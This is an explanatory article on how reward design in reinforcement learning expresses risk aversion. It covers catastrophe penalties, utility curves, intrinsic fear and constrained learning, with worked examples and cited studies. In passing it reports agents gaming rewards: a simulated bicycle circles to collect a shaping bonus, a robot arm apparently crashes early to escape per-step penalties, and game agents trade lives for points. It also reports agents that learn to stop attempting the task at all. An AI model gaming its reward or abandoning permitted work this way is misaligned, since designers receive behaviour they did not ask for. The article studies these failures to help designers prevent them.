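# Risk-averse and risk-seeking rewards for avoiding catastrophic actions in reinforcement learning agents

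## How a reward can express an attitude to risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each step, under a rule written by its designer, and the usual methods train the program to make the total as large as possible on average. A rare disaster has little effect on that average, so the program can learn to take actions that usually earn a high reward but occasionally end in disaster. A designer who wants the program to avoid such risks can change the reward or how the program uses it. The opposite changes produce a program that seeks risks.

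### Rewards, returns and policies

The learning program is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At any moment the environment is in some *state*, such as a robot's position and battery level. When the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that may be negative. The *reward function* is the rule that determines this number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving the policy.

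The agent maximises the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor such as 0.99 for each further step, so that a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The *expected return* is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

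Q-learning, a common method, makes it easy to see how the averaging gets in. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which is its current estimate of the return to come. After an action that earned reward r and led to state s′, it revises the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here γ is the discount factor, α is a small learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in the new state. The entry is in effect a running average of what has followed the action. One terrible outcome lowers it by a fraction α of the damage, and later ordinary outcomes raise it again.

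### A shortcut that usually pays

Suppose an agent must choose between two routes. The safe route pays 8 for certain. The shortcut pays 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 with probability 0.001. The shortcut's expected return is

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99

which is more than 8, so an agent that maximises expected return takes the shortcut every time. Such an agent is *risk-neutral*: it values a gamble at exactly its average outcome. Over a thousand trips it collects 8,990 on average, against 8,000 by the safe route, and the chance of at least one disaster along the way is about 63%.

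Whether this is a mistake depends on what the −1000 stands for. If it is a wrecked van in a large fleet, the risk-neutral agent is right and caution would only cost the owner money. If it is a death, most designers would call it a *catastrophe*, an outcome so bad that they would give up much ordinary reward to make it rarer. Then either −1000 understates the harm or the average is the wrong way to weigh it. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of control methods, make the second criticism of the risk-neutral approach in general. It ignores everything about the distribution of outcomes except the mean, so it rates two policies with the same average as equal, even if one of them never does any harm.

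### Utility curves and certainty equivalents

The classical way to express an attitude to risk is to value outcomes on a nonlinear scale. Wang and Chapman trace this approach to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 studied the idea that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people. A *utility function* u converts each outcome x into its worth, u(x), and the decision-maker maximises average utility instead of average outcome.

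The shape of the curve carries the attitude to risk. On a concave curve, one that flattens as outcomes improve, an extra unit of gain adds less than a unit of loss takes away, so a gamble is worth less than its average. That is *risk aversion*. A convex curve steepens as outcomes improve, a gamble is worth more than its average, and the decision-maker is *risk-seeking*. A straight line gives risk neutrality. (Wang and Chapman work with costs, where smaller is better, and there the convex curve is the cautious one. Much of the engineering literature does the same, and it is an easy place to go wrong.)

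Even a crude concave utility curve, which counts gains at face value and doubles losses, is enough to change the agent's choice of route. The safe route still has a utility of 8, but the shortcut now has 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−2000) = 7.99, so the agent narrowly rejects it. With a convex curve that halves losses, the shortcut has a utility of 9.49, so the agent takes it.

These figures can be read as *certainty equivalents*. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. To find it, take the average utility and run it backwards through the curve:

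CE = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

where X is the uncertain outcome and E the average. Since all three curves leave gains at face value, the shortcut's certainty equivalent is 7.99 for the cautious agent, 8.99 for the neutral one and 9.49 for the risk-seeker. The advantage of the certainty equivalent over raw utility is that it comes in the same units as the outcomes, so one can lay it directly beside the safe 8. John Pratt, in a paper of 1964, gave the bend in the curve a number: minus the second derivative of u, divided by the first. For a small gamble, half that number times the variance is roughly the amount by which the certainty equivalent falls short of the average.

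Why average the utilities at all, having just given up averaging the outcomes? The standard answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for reinforcement learning. It starts from four conditions on someone's preferences among gambles:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
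- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: for a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists whose average ranks all gambles in order of preference. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so only its shape depends on the preferences.

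Continuity is the condition most relevant to catastrophes. It rules out treating any outcome as infinitely bad. However bad the outcome valued at −1000 is, there must be some probability of success, the *indifference point*, at which the shortcut and the safe route are equally good. A designer who rejects continuity has to explain why the agent should ever leave the garage, since any trip carries some risk of catastrophe. Some people will still find it offensive to put a finite value on outcomes where lives are at stake.

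### The designer's objective and the agent's reward

A reward function ordinarily both scores an agent's behaviour and steers its learning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these roles evaluation and guidance, and a designer can use different numbers for each. The *designer's objective* is how the designer judges the agent's behaviour, and the *subjective reward* is what the agent learns from. For example, a designer of chess programs who cares only about winning might still reward the program for capturing a queen, because wins are too rare to learn from quickly.

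A group of researchers centred on the University of Michigan turned this freedom into a well-defined problem. Take a set of candidate reward functions. For each candidate R, let the agent learn from it in the environment, and score the resulting history h by the designer's objective U. The *optimal reward* is the candidate with the highest average score:

R* = arg max E[U(h)], with h the history that the agent produces when it learns from R

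If the designer's own objective is among the candidate rewards, the optimal reward by definition never does worse than that objective. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, found that it can do better. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The objective counted only the steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not count, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the best gave the agent a penalty of 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and 0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, an extra penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward included an extra penalty for thirst. The useful range was narrow, because rewards with larger thirst penalties kept the agent well watered but underfed.

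An agent rewarded only for the outcome its designer wants can do far worse than one given a different reward. In a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an agent hunted for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. It could not see a worm until it reached it, and its planning method treated the current observation as the complete state, so it did not keep track of which corridors it had just found empty. When rewarded only for eating, the agent got stuck and ate an average of 1.086 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.51. The best reward put a small weight on eating and a much larger one on actions the agent had not tried recently from the same spot. With that reward, the agent ate 408.70 worms.

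A good subjective reward can even contradict the objective one. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis from the same group, gave a Q-learning agent a choice between worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, and fish, worth 1 each. Fish were harder to get because the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, and learning to do this took about 12,000 steps. For agents with lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms attractive and punished eating fish, because too little time remained to benefit from fishing. From 26,000 steps upwards, it did the reverse. An agent that learned from the designer's own values did not benefit from switching to fish until its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

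Altered rewards helped all of these agents because they were limited by a short life or a poor memory. An agent with no limits should receive the designer's objective. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied the limitation directly by letting an agent plan between 0 and 9 steps ahead in the worm corridors, this time with the worm in view, and searching for the best reward at each depth. At depth 0 the agent acted at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 and beyond it could foresee every worm, and no altered reward improved on the designer's own. At the depths in between, the altered reward helped a good deal, in some cases as much as two further steps of planning.

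None of these experiments included a rare disaster, so their relevance to risk is an inference, but I think a short calculation strongly supports it.

A Q-learning agent that tries the shortcut 500 times has a 61% chance of never meeting the disaster, in which case it will value the shortcut at 10. Raising the disaster penalty from −1000 to −2000, or to −2 million, makes no difference to an agent that has never received it. A charge of 3 for entering the shortcut does make a difference, because it applies on every trip. The agent's estimate falls to 7, and it switches to the safe route. As with the thirst charge, somebody has to choose the right size, and the charge stays in force even if the shortcut later becomes safe.

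Finding a good reward also takes computation. The Michigan group mostly searched by brute force, running agents through whole lifetimes under as many as 54,000 reward functions in one experiment, which is practical only in a simulator, where disasters do no harm. Bratman and colleagues built agents that spend part of their computing time learning a better reward while they act. On small grid worlds and the board game Othello, these agents did better than conventional agents with the same computing time per decision.

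### Two senses of reward shaping

People often call such changes *reward shaping*. In the loose sense, the phrase covers any change to the reward that steers learning. In the strict sense, it means adding a separate term to what the designer treats as the true reward, so that the agent learns sooner how to earn the true reward.

Such additions can backfire. Sorg recounts how, in 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small bonus for travelling in the right direction but no penalty for travelling in the wrong one, so it rode in circles and collected the bonus on each lap. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which added terms are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and many researchers now use the word "shaping" only for those terms.

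That guarantee makes strict shaping unsuitable for changing an agent's attitude to risk, so a reward that makes an agent cautious is shaping only in the loose sense. If the best policy under the true reward is to take the shortcut, it is still the best policy after the shaping term is added. The agent may take longer to learn the shortcut, but with enough experience it will learn it. Singh and colleagues make the corresponding point about limited agents. Their worm-hunter needed a lasting change of behaviour, and the effect of a strict shaping term wears off as the agent learns.

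### Where the attitude to risk can go

A designer can express caution through the size of the penalty, a curve applied to the return, the objective, or the learning rule.

Changing the penalty is the simplest option. With the disaster at −2000, the shortcut averages 7.99 and the agent refuses it. Every standard algorithm still works. The agent remains risk-neutral, so it will still accept ordinary gambles, such as an even chance of 17 or nothing instead of a sure 8, which may be exactly what the designer wants.

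On a single trip, a curve that doubles losses has the same effect as the doubled penalty, but over a longer run their effects can differ. Suppose the agent has already collected 2,000 before it reaches the fork. The disaster would now leave it with a return of 1,000, which is still a gain, and the curve doesn't change gains. The shortcut is therefore worth 2,008.99 on average, compared with 2,008 for the other route, and the agent takes it. The doubled penalty would still have stopped it. Most curves make the agent's caution depend in this way on what it has already collected, though one exponential family, known as CARA, does not.

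The agent may therefore need to know what it has already received. Bowling and colleagues give a small example. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total, with a large penalty for variance. The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. A risk-neutral agent whose state does not record the first number cannot learn this policy from any reward that depends only on the latest step. Adding that number to the state solves the problem.

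The remaining option is to keep the rewards unchanged and have the agent maximise something other than their average. The most extreme criterion scores each policy by its worst possible outcome, so the shortcut would score −1000 even if the disaster had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening. Wang and Chapman describe a range of criteria between this and the plain average. One is the average minus a multiple of the variance. Another is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases, which is −91 for the worst 1% of shortcut trips.

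Some of these criteria break the conditions behind expected utility. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that must maximise one total while keeping the average of another at or above zero. It rejects a gamble that scores high on the first total but averages below zero on the second, and takes a safer alternative. If both options are mixed half and half with a third that averages well above zero on the second total, the mixture containing the rejected gamble meets the limit, and the agent prefers it to the other mixture. This is awkward for a designer who set the limit to keep harm rare, because the agent can take a dangerous action as long as safe ones raise the average enough.

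## Setting the penalty for a catastrophe

The simplest way to make an agent avoid a catastrophe is to give the catastrophe a large negative reward. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes such penalties as current research practice, and gives the example of penalising a robot that carries a glass of water over sensitive equipment. Many designers choose the size of the penalty by trial and error, but they can also calculate it from the failure rate they are prepared to accept.

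### From a tolerable failure rate to a penalty

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) introduces a method for auditing published driving rewards that works equally well for choosing a penalty. The designer picks three complete runs: a safe default that the agent can always achieve, often by doing nothing, and the good and bad outcomes of a gamble. In the paper's video-game example, the default is to finish the level at once with a single action. The gamble is to collect more points first, which either succeeds or ends with time running out.

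If G is the return of a run and p the probability that the gamble succeeds, the agent is indifferent between gambling and playing safe when

G(safe) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(failure)

Writing q for the failure probability 1 − p and rearranging gives

q = [G(success) − G(safe)] / [G(success) − G(failure)]

The agent gambles whenever the chance of failure is below q. If the default returns 0, success returns 1 and failure returns −C, then one failure cancels out C successes, and q = 1/(1 + C). A designer who will tolerate a 1% failure rate needs C = 99, and one who will tolerate one in a million needs C = 999,999.

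The default is worth 8 and a successful shortcut is worth 10. At a failure rate of 0.001, the agent is indifferent between the two when failure is worth (8 − 9.99)/0.001 = −1990, so it declines the shortcut if the penalty exceeds 1990. At the original failure value of −1000, the agent would accept any shortcut that failed less than once in 505 trips. Lowering that threshold to one in a million would require a penalty of 1,999,990.

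People have to choose the tolerable rate. Knox and colleagues point out that drivers already make this kind of judgement when they stay home in severe weather. Most people will find a rate easier to discuss than the reward value of a death, as long as the question states the unit, such as per trip. At a rate of one catastrophe per million trips, a fleet making 10,000 trips a day would have one about every hundred days on average, even though the rate sounds cautious.

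### When a penalty is enough

A larger penalty leaves the agent risk-neutral in reward but makes it risk-averse about physical outcomes. If a wrecked van costs its owner 1000 and the designer sets the penalty at 2000, the agent turns down some shortcuts that would earn the owner more money on average, so it is risk-averse about money.

A fixed penalty is often all the designer needs. It is enough when the designer can name the catastrophe, the system can detect it, one occurrence is about as bad as another, and the designer is content for the agent to maximize expected reward in everything else. It works poorly for losses that become disastrous only when they add up, such as small trading losses that end in bankruptcy, and it does nothing about catastrophes that nobody thought to list.

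The calculation also assumes that the three returns include everything that follows from the choice, which is easy to get wrong in a long run. Discounting shrinks the penalty for a crash that comes long after the mistake that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a gap of a hundred steps, the stated penalty has to be about 2.7 times as large to compensate. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy safe. The threshold depends on the discount rate, the other rewards and the longest time that can pass before an unavoidable failure arrives. Chance raises it further. In *ROSARL* (2023), an agent on a grid with lava needed a larger penalty to stay safe when its steps were more likely to slip. For agents that are also rewarded for varying their actions, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) gives a weaker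 guarantee that, for any tolerance above zero, some penalty will bring the risk below it.

A crash that ends the run also takes away whatever the agent would have earned afterwards. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), ordinary driving earned between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent learned to drive safely even with no collision penalty, as long as its rewards stopped after a collision. If the remaining rewards are mostly negative, crashing early can instead improve the agent's return. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm reached past pillars and was penalized at every step for time and for distance from its goal. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the run, the version without the paper's added safety term eventually collided 100% of the time. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, but a plausible cause is that crashing early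 spared the agent the remaining penalties. Seeing runs get shorter while returns improve is a reason to suspect the same problem in other agents. In the paper's main experiments, the collision penalty was 0.2 per step and the run continued.

### Agents that stop trying

Early in training, an agent is unskilled, so most risks are not worth taking. If the penalty is already at full size, the agent may learn to avoid the task altogether. This happened in *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, when the collision penalty outweighed the reward for parking. While still exploring, the agent learned that entering the narrow space between parked cars carried a high risk of a large penalty.

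The agent may then never find out that it could have improved. Many agents choose actions at random, with probabilities that training adjusts. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies systems that can decline to answer and lose reward for errors. It shows that the learning signal for an action equals the action's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the current average. An action that the agent has almost stopped taking therefore produces almost no signal, however good it has become. The paper also proves that a policy with a separate adjustable number for each prompt does not collapse in this way. In a numerical check, such a policy answered 25.9% of prompts, exactly the share that a rational rule would answer. Networks are at risk because learning to abstain on hard cases can spill over to easy ones.

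When an agent learns to stay put, its collision rate and success rate both fall to zero, and its return settles at the value of the safe default. To find out whether this is a failure, the designer can score the most competent policy available, perhaps a hand-written one, under the same reward. If that policy beats the default, the agent is stuck with a worse policy than it could have. If it doesn't, no available policy is safe enough to meet the designer's standard, and staying put is correct.

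For an agent that is stuck, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. They treat the small early penalty as temporary shaping and keep the true reward fixed as part of the task, so once the schedule ends, the best policy is the one the designer originally asked for. They also mention starting from a policy that already performs well.

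The indifference formula shows how fast the penalty C can rise. With the default worth 0 and success worth 1, an agent that fails 20% of the time is better off idle once C exceeds 4. At a failure rate of 1% the limit is 99, and at 0.1% it is 999. A sensible schedule keeps C below the limit for the agent's current failure rate and raises C as that rate drops. If the agent stops improving at 0.1% and the true C is a million, it will correctly go idle near the end of the schedule.

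Where collisions are common, even a small penalty can greatly reduce them. In *The One RING* (2024), an indoor navigation system for robots of many shapes, a penalty of 0.1 cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of runs without any collision from 46.90% to 60.57%. Collisions already slowed the robots down, so the penalty added to an existing incentive to avoid them. A 4% collision rate is acceptable for bumping into furniture, but it is far too high for catastrophes.

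### Penalties the agent rarely meets

At low failure rates, the agent may hardly ever receive the penalty. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers an agent whose runs return between −1 and 1, except that an accident returns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average return by pr, so r must be much larger than 1/p to have a substantial effect on the average. But the variance of the return then grows roughly as pr², which makes the average very hard to estimate. The agent also needs an average of 1/p runs to see one accident, which is a billion runs at the accident rate the paper considers.

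In the shortcut example, with the penalty at 2000, the two routes differ by only 0.01 in average return, while the return of a single shortcut trip has a standard deviation of about 64. The agent would need about 40 million trips to bring the standard error of the average down to the size of that difference. With the penalty at 4000, the difference is 2.01 and about 4,000 trips are enough. This is a reason to set the penalty well above the threshold, although the agent will then also refuse shortcuts the designer would have accepted. No penalty can bring the number much below 1,000 trips, because the agent has to experience the disaster to learn about it.

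A designer can spot this failure by counting the catastrophes in the training log. If there are none, the penalty has had no effect. If there are a few, repeated training runs will tend to produce cautious agents when the agent happened to crash during training and reckless agents when it didn't.

### Large penalties in neural networks

In a complicated environment, an agent estimates Q-values with a neural network instead of a table, and a huge penalty can disrupt the network's other estimates. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that when the values a network must predict double, the adjustments to its lower layers quadruple. In one experiment, they trained a network to convert binary numbers up to 1023 to decimal, but showed it 65,535 once in every thousand examples. The standard training method worked best with steps so small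 that the network hardly improved between appearances of the large number. In a reinforcement learning agent, a jump in the error on ordinary states just after a catastrophe is a sign of the same problem.

For years the usual way to prevent such jumps was *reward clipping*. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early paper on deep Q-learning, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that the same settings would work for seven games. The paper acknowledged that the agent could not then tell large rewards from small ones. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips rewards this way for training, although it reports the real scores.

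If rewards are clipped, the size of a large penalty makes no difference. Suppose the agent in the running example earns 1 for each parcel, delivering 8 by the safe route and 10 by the shortcut. After clipping, a disaster gives a reward of −1 and the shortcut averages 9.989, so the agent takes it whether the designer set the penalty at −10 or −2 million. A designer can quickly test for this by multiplying the penalty by a hundred, training again with the same random seed, and seeing whether anything changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against clipping without regard to the mission in applications such as healthcare and drone control.

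Some alternatives keep rewards of different sizes distinct but need care. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses raw rewards and compresses the value estimates with a function that acts like a square root on large numbers, whether positive or negative. Because the network averages values after compressing them, the function works like a utility curve that is convex for negative values, which makes the agent risk-seeking about losses. If we leave out the function's small linear term, the agent prefers the shortcut until the penalty reaches about 99,000, compared with 1,990 under plain averaging.

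van Hasselt and colleagues propose a method called Pop-Art, which avoids this problem. It keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of the values and trains the network on rescaled ones. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions in the original units stay the same. On 57 Atari games, an agent trained on unclipped rewards with Pop-Art did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32. It also learned to hunt ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man*, which the clipped agent had valued no more than pellets.

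### Intrinsic fear

An agent that has learned from experience to avoid a catastrophe can still forget. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from a store of recent experience. Once the agent behaves safely, the old catastrophes drop out of the store, the network's estimates for those states drift, and the agent may enter them again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues argue in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) that a larger penalty cannot prevent this, because the penalty disappears from the store along with the catastrophe.

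Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the *fear radius*. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within that radius into a permanent danger store and the earlier states of the run into a safe store. It trains F on equal numbers from both. The Q-network then learns towards the target

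r + γ max Q(s′, b) − λ F(s′)

where the *fear factor* λ sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from zero. The agent therefore pays a charge whenever it comes near a catastrophe, much like a toll on the shortcut, and it no longer has to crash to be reminded.

Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to show the problem. A player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN soon learned to stay on the hill, but then began always moving uphill and kept falling off. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling off within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short radius sometimes failed because the agent could no longer recover five moves before the fall. A radius of 20 worked much better. An ordinary DQN did no better when it was shown its past catastrophes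 more often.

The results on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were more mixed. The agents with intrinsic fear scored higher on all three. On *Asteroids* they also lost fewer lives, but on *Seaquest* they lost about as many as the ordinary DQN and may have scored more by trading lives for points. On *Freeway* the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed.

Lipton and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the fear penalty can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states at most a fraction ε of the time, the average reward per step falls by at most λε, which is 0.04 when λ is 40 and ε is 0.001. But ε is large for many useful tasks, since a surgical robot or a car on a mountain road is always a few steps from disaster. The method also needs enough catastrophes to train on, and someone to label them after they happen.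 Because F is trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous states, its output probably overstates the true risk, so λ can't simply be set from the indifference formula. The catastrophes in these experiments were also frequent and harmless, so the results show that the method prevents forgetting, but not whether it can teach an agent about a one-in-a-million event.

### Penalties and constraints

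A designer who knows the tolerable failure rate can also give it to the training algorithm directly: maximise the ordinary return, subject to a failure rate of at most d. The usual way to solve such a problem still involves a penalty λ, but the algorithm adjusts it during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured failure rate − d))

where η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

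Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this should be the default in deep learning whenever a requirement is not negotiable. A fixed coefficient determines how performance is traded against violations, but the designer learns what level of violation it produces only after training. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. The adaptive method hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest fixed coefficient. They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. In another case, finding the right coefficient took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. Neither test involved reinforcement learning, but researchers in that field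 report similar trouble. *CSPO* (2026) notes that penalty methods often need large coefficients specific to each problem, which make learning noisier and agents too cautious.

Sometimes no fixed penalty gives the required result. Suppose the designer allows one disaster in 2,000 trips, and the best policy within that limit takes the shortcut on half of all trips. An agent with a fixed penalty always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1990 and never takes it if the penalty is above 1990. The adaptive penalty can oscillate around 1990 in such a case, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates to make their own example of this kind converge. A designer may well find it absurd for an agent to take the risk on only half of its trips. If so, the designer is really willing to trade disasters against reward at some rate, and a fixed penalty expresses that better. Ramirez and colleagues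 likewise recommend penalties for anything the designer is willing to trade off.

They also argue that a stated limit on the probability of catastrophe makes a team more accountable. A team under pressure can lower a penalty coefficient and call it tuning, but raising the limit from one in a million to one in a thousand plainly changes the requirement.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys several other ways to enforce a limit. Some add the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, so that the agent can act more carefully as the budget runs out. Others, beginning with Constrained Policy Optimization in 2017, restrict each update so that the policy stays approximately within the limit. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) instead adds a safety layer that corrects a dangerous action before the agent carries it out. In its simulated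 tasks, penalties helped in some cases and hurt in others, while agents with the safety layer never broke a constraint.

A limit on the failure rate is only as reliable as the measurement of that rate, and a few thousand runs cannot confirm a rate of one in a million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore take safety out of the learning. In their self-driving car design, the learned part chooses goals, such as a target speed or which car to let in. A planner that does not learn then picks the path, which must stay on the road and not come too close to where the planner expects another vehicle to be. The agent does not have to crash to learn these rules, but how well they protect it depends on how well the planner predicts what other drivers will do.

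## Curving the reward so that gambles lose their appeal

A fixed penalty applies to one specified disaster. Some losses vary in size, or do serious harm only when they add up. For those, a designer needs a rule that assigns a value to every possible total, such as a concave utility curve. Getting an agent to apply the curve to its whole return is hard because the reward arrives one step at a time.

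### Exponential utility

The curve that researchers use most is exponential:

u(x) = (1 − e^(−kx)) / k

Here x is the return, and the positive number k sets the strength of the aversion. For amounts much smaller than 1/k the curve is nearly straight, so the agent is close to risk-neutral. Losses well beyond 1/k count for far more than their face value. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain return X is

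CE = −(1/k) ln E[e^(−kX)]

With k = 0.001, the shortcut, which pays 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 otherwise, has a certainty equivalent of

−1000 × ln(0.999 × e^(−0.01) + 0.001 × e) = 8.26

Suppose a safe route always gives a reward of 8, while a shortcut gives 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 with probability 0.001. The shortcut's expected reward is 8.99, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes it. Now suppose the agent instead maximizes the expected value of −exp(−kR), where R is the reward and a larger k makes the agent more risk-averse. With k = 0.002, the shortcut's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward the agent would value equally, is 6.74, so the agent takes the safe route. It switches from the shortcut to the safe route when k rises above about 0.00123.

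On a single trip, the curve has much the same effect as a larger penalty. The disaster counts as −1718 when k is 0.001 and as −3195 when k is 0.002, while a risk-neutral agent stops gambling when the penalty reaches 1990.

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), a survey of the theory, gives the average return minus k/2 times the variance as an approximation for small k. This approximation is inaccurate for rare disasters. At k = 0.01, the approximate value of the shortcut is 3.89, but the exact value is −313, which means the agent would rather lose 313 for certain than take the shortcut once.

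A designer can choose k, like a penalty, by starting from a tolerable failure rate. To make the agent refuse any shortcut that fails more than once in a million trips, k has to be about 0.0098. That is only eight times the value needed for one in a thousand, whereas a plain penalty would have to grow a thousandfold. This larger k barely lowers the value of small gambles. The agent values an even chance of 17 or nothing at 8.15, so it still prefers that gamble to a sure 8. But such a steep curve magnifies mistakes about the size of the harm. If the true harm of the disaster is 1200 and the designer wrote 1000, the agent gives it about a seventh of the weight it should have.

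Exponential utility also stays below 1/k however large the gain, so no gain can justify some risks. With k = 0.002, an agent that can stay put and earn nothing refuses any gamble with more than about a 13.5% chance of losing 1000, whatever the prize. With k = 0.0098, the limit is about one chance in 18,000. A risk-neutral agent with a finite penalty has no such limit, because a big enough prize always outweighs the penalty.

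This utility is also called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because Pratt's measure of the bend equals k everywhere on the curve. If the agent has already collected w, then e^(−k(w + X)) factors into e^(−kw) times e^(−kX), so the certainty equivalent rises by w. An agent with k = 0.002 that has collected 2,000 values the shortcut at 2,006.74 and the safe route at 2,008, so it still declines the shortcut. With the curve that only doubles losses, an agent that has collected 2,000 takes it.

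Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same property to a gambler making a series of even-money bets. Suppose she wins each bet with probability 0.6. If her utility is the logarithm of her capital, she stakes 20% of it, which is 100 out of 500 or 10,000 out of 50,000. If her utility is exponential with k = 0.001 and she can borrow, she stakes about 203 whether she has 500 or 50,000, however many games remain.

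Exponential utility's constant risk aversion is sometimes a fault. Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019), in *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that exponential utility is convenient to analyse but hardly fits real problems. They describe a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin and goes bankrupt at zero. She is in serious danger with 3 dollars left, but with 3,000 she is safe for thousands of bets. They use the example to criticise limits on variance and similar measures, but it also counts against exponential utility, since an agent with that utility for money would treat the next bet the same way in both positions. They propose simulating the process and fitting a risk function to the bankruptcies. A separate penalty for bankruptcy would be simpler where the designer can specify the threshold.

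### Curving each step or the whole run

The obvious way to install a curve is to apply it to each reward as it arrives. This usually gives the wrong result.

Suppose an agent takes two steps, each paying 0 or 100. It can receive 0 and then 100 for certain, or flip a coin to receive either 0 twice or 100 twice. Both options average a total of 100. If the designer takes the square root of each step's reward, the sure option scores 0 + 10 = 10. The coin flip scores 0 or 20, which also averages 10, so the agent is still indifferent. If the designer takes the square root of the total instead, the sure option still scores 10, but the coin flip averages half of √200, or about 7.07, so the agent prefers the sure option.

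The per-step curve instead makes the agent prefer rewards spread evenly over time. A sure 30 followed by another sure 30 scores 10.95, while a sure 0 followed by a sure 100 scores 10, so the agent chooses the first and gives up 40 units of return even though neither option carries any risk. The agent's preferences also depend on how often the reward arrives, since 100 in a single step scores 10 but 1 per step for a hundred steps scores 100. If total return falls but its spread doesn't narrow, that is a sign that the curve was wrongly applied to each step.

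No other per-step rule can succeed where the square root fails. Let x be the agent's new reward for a step whose original reward was 0, and y its new reward for a step whose original reward was 100. The sure option is worth x + y. The coin flip is worth half of 2x plus half of 2y, which is also x + y, so no choice of x and y breaks the tie. Discounting does not help. With discounting, the flip is worth exactly the average of two sure options, "0 then 100" and "100 then 0". A cautious agent should prefer both of them to the flip, which is impossible because two values cannot both exceed their average.

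### What a per-step reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A *Markovian* reward depends only on the current state and action. They count such a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies as the designer would. They require this because training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too.

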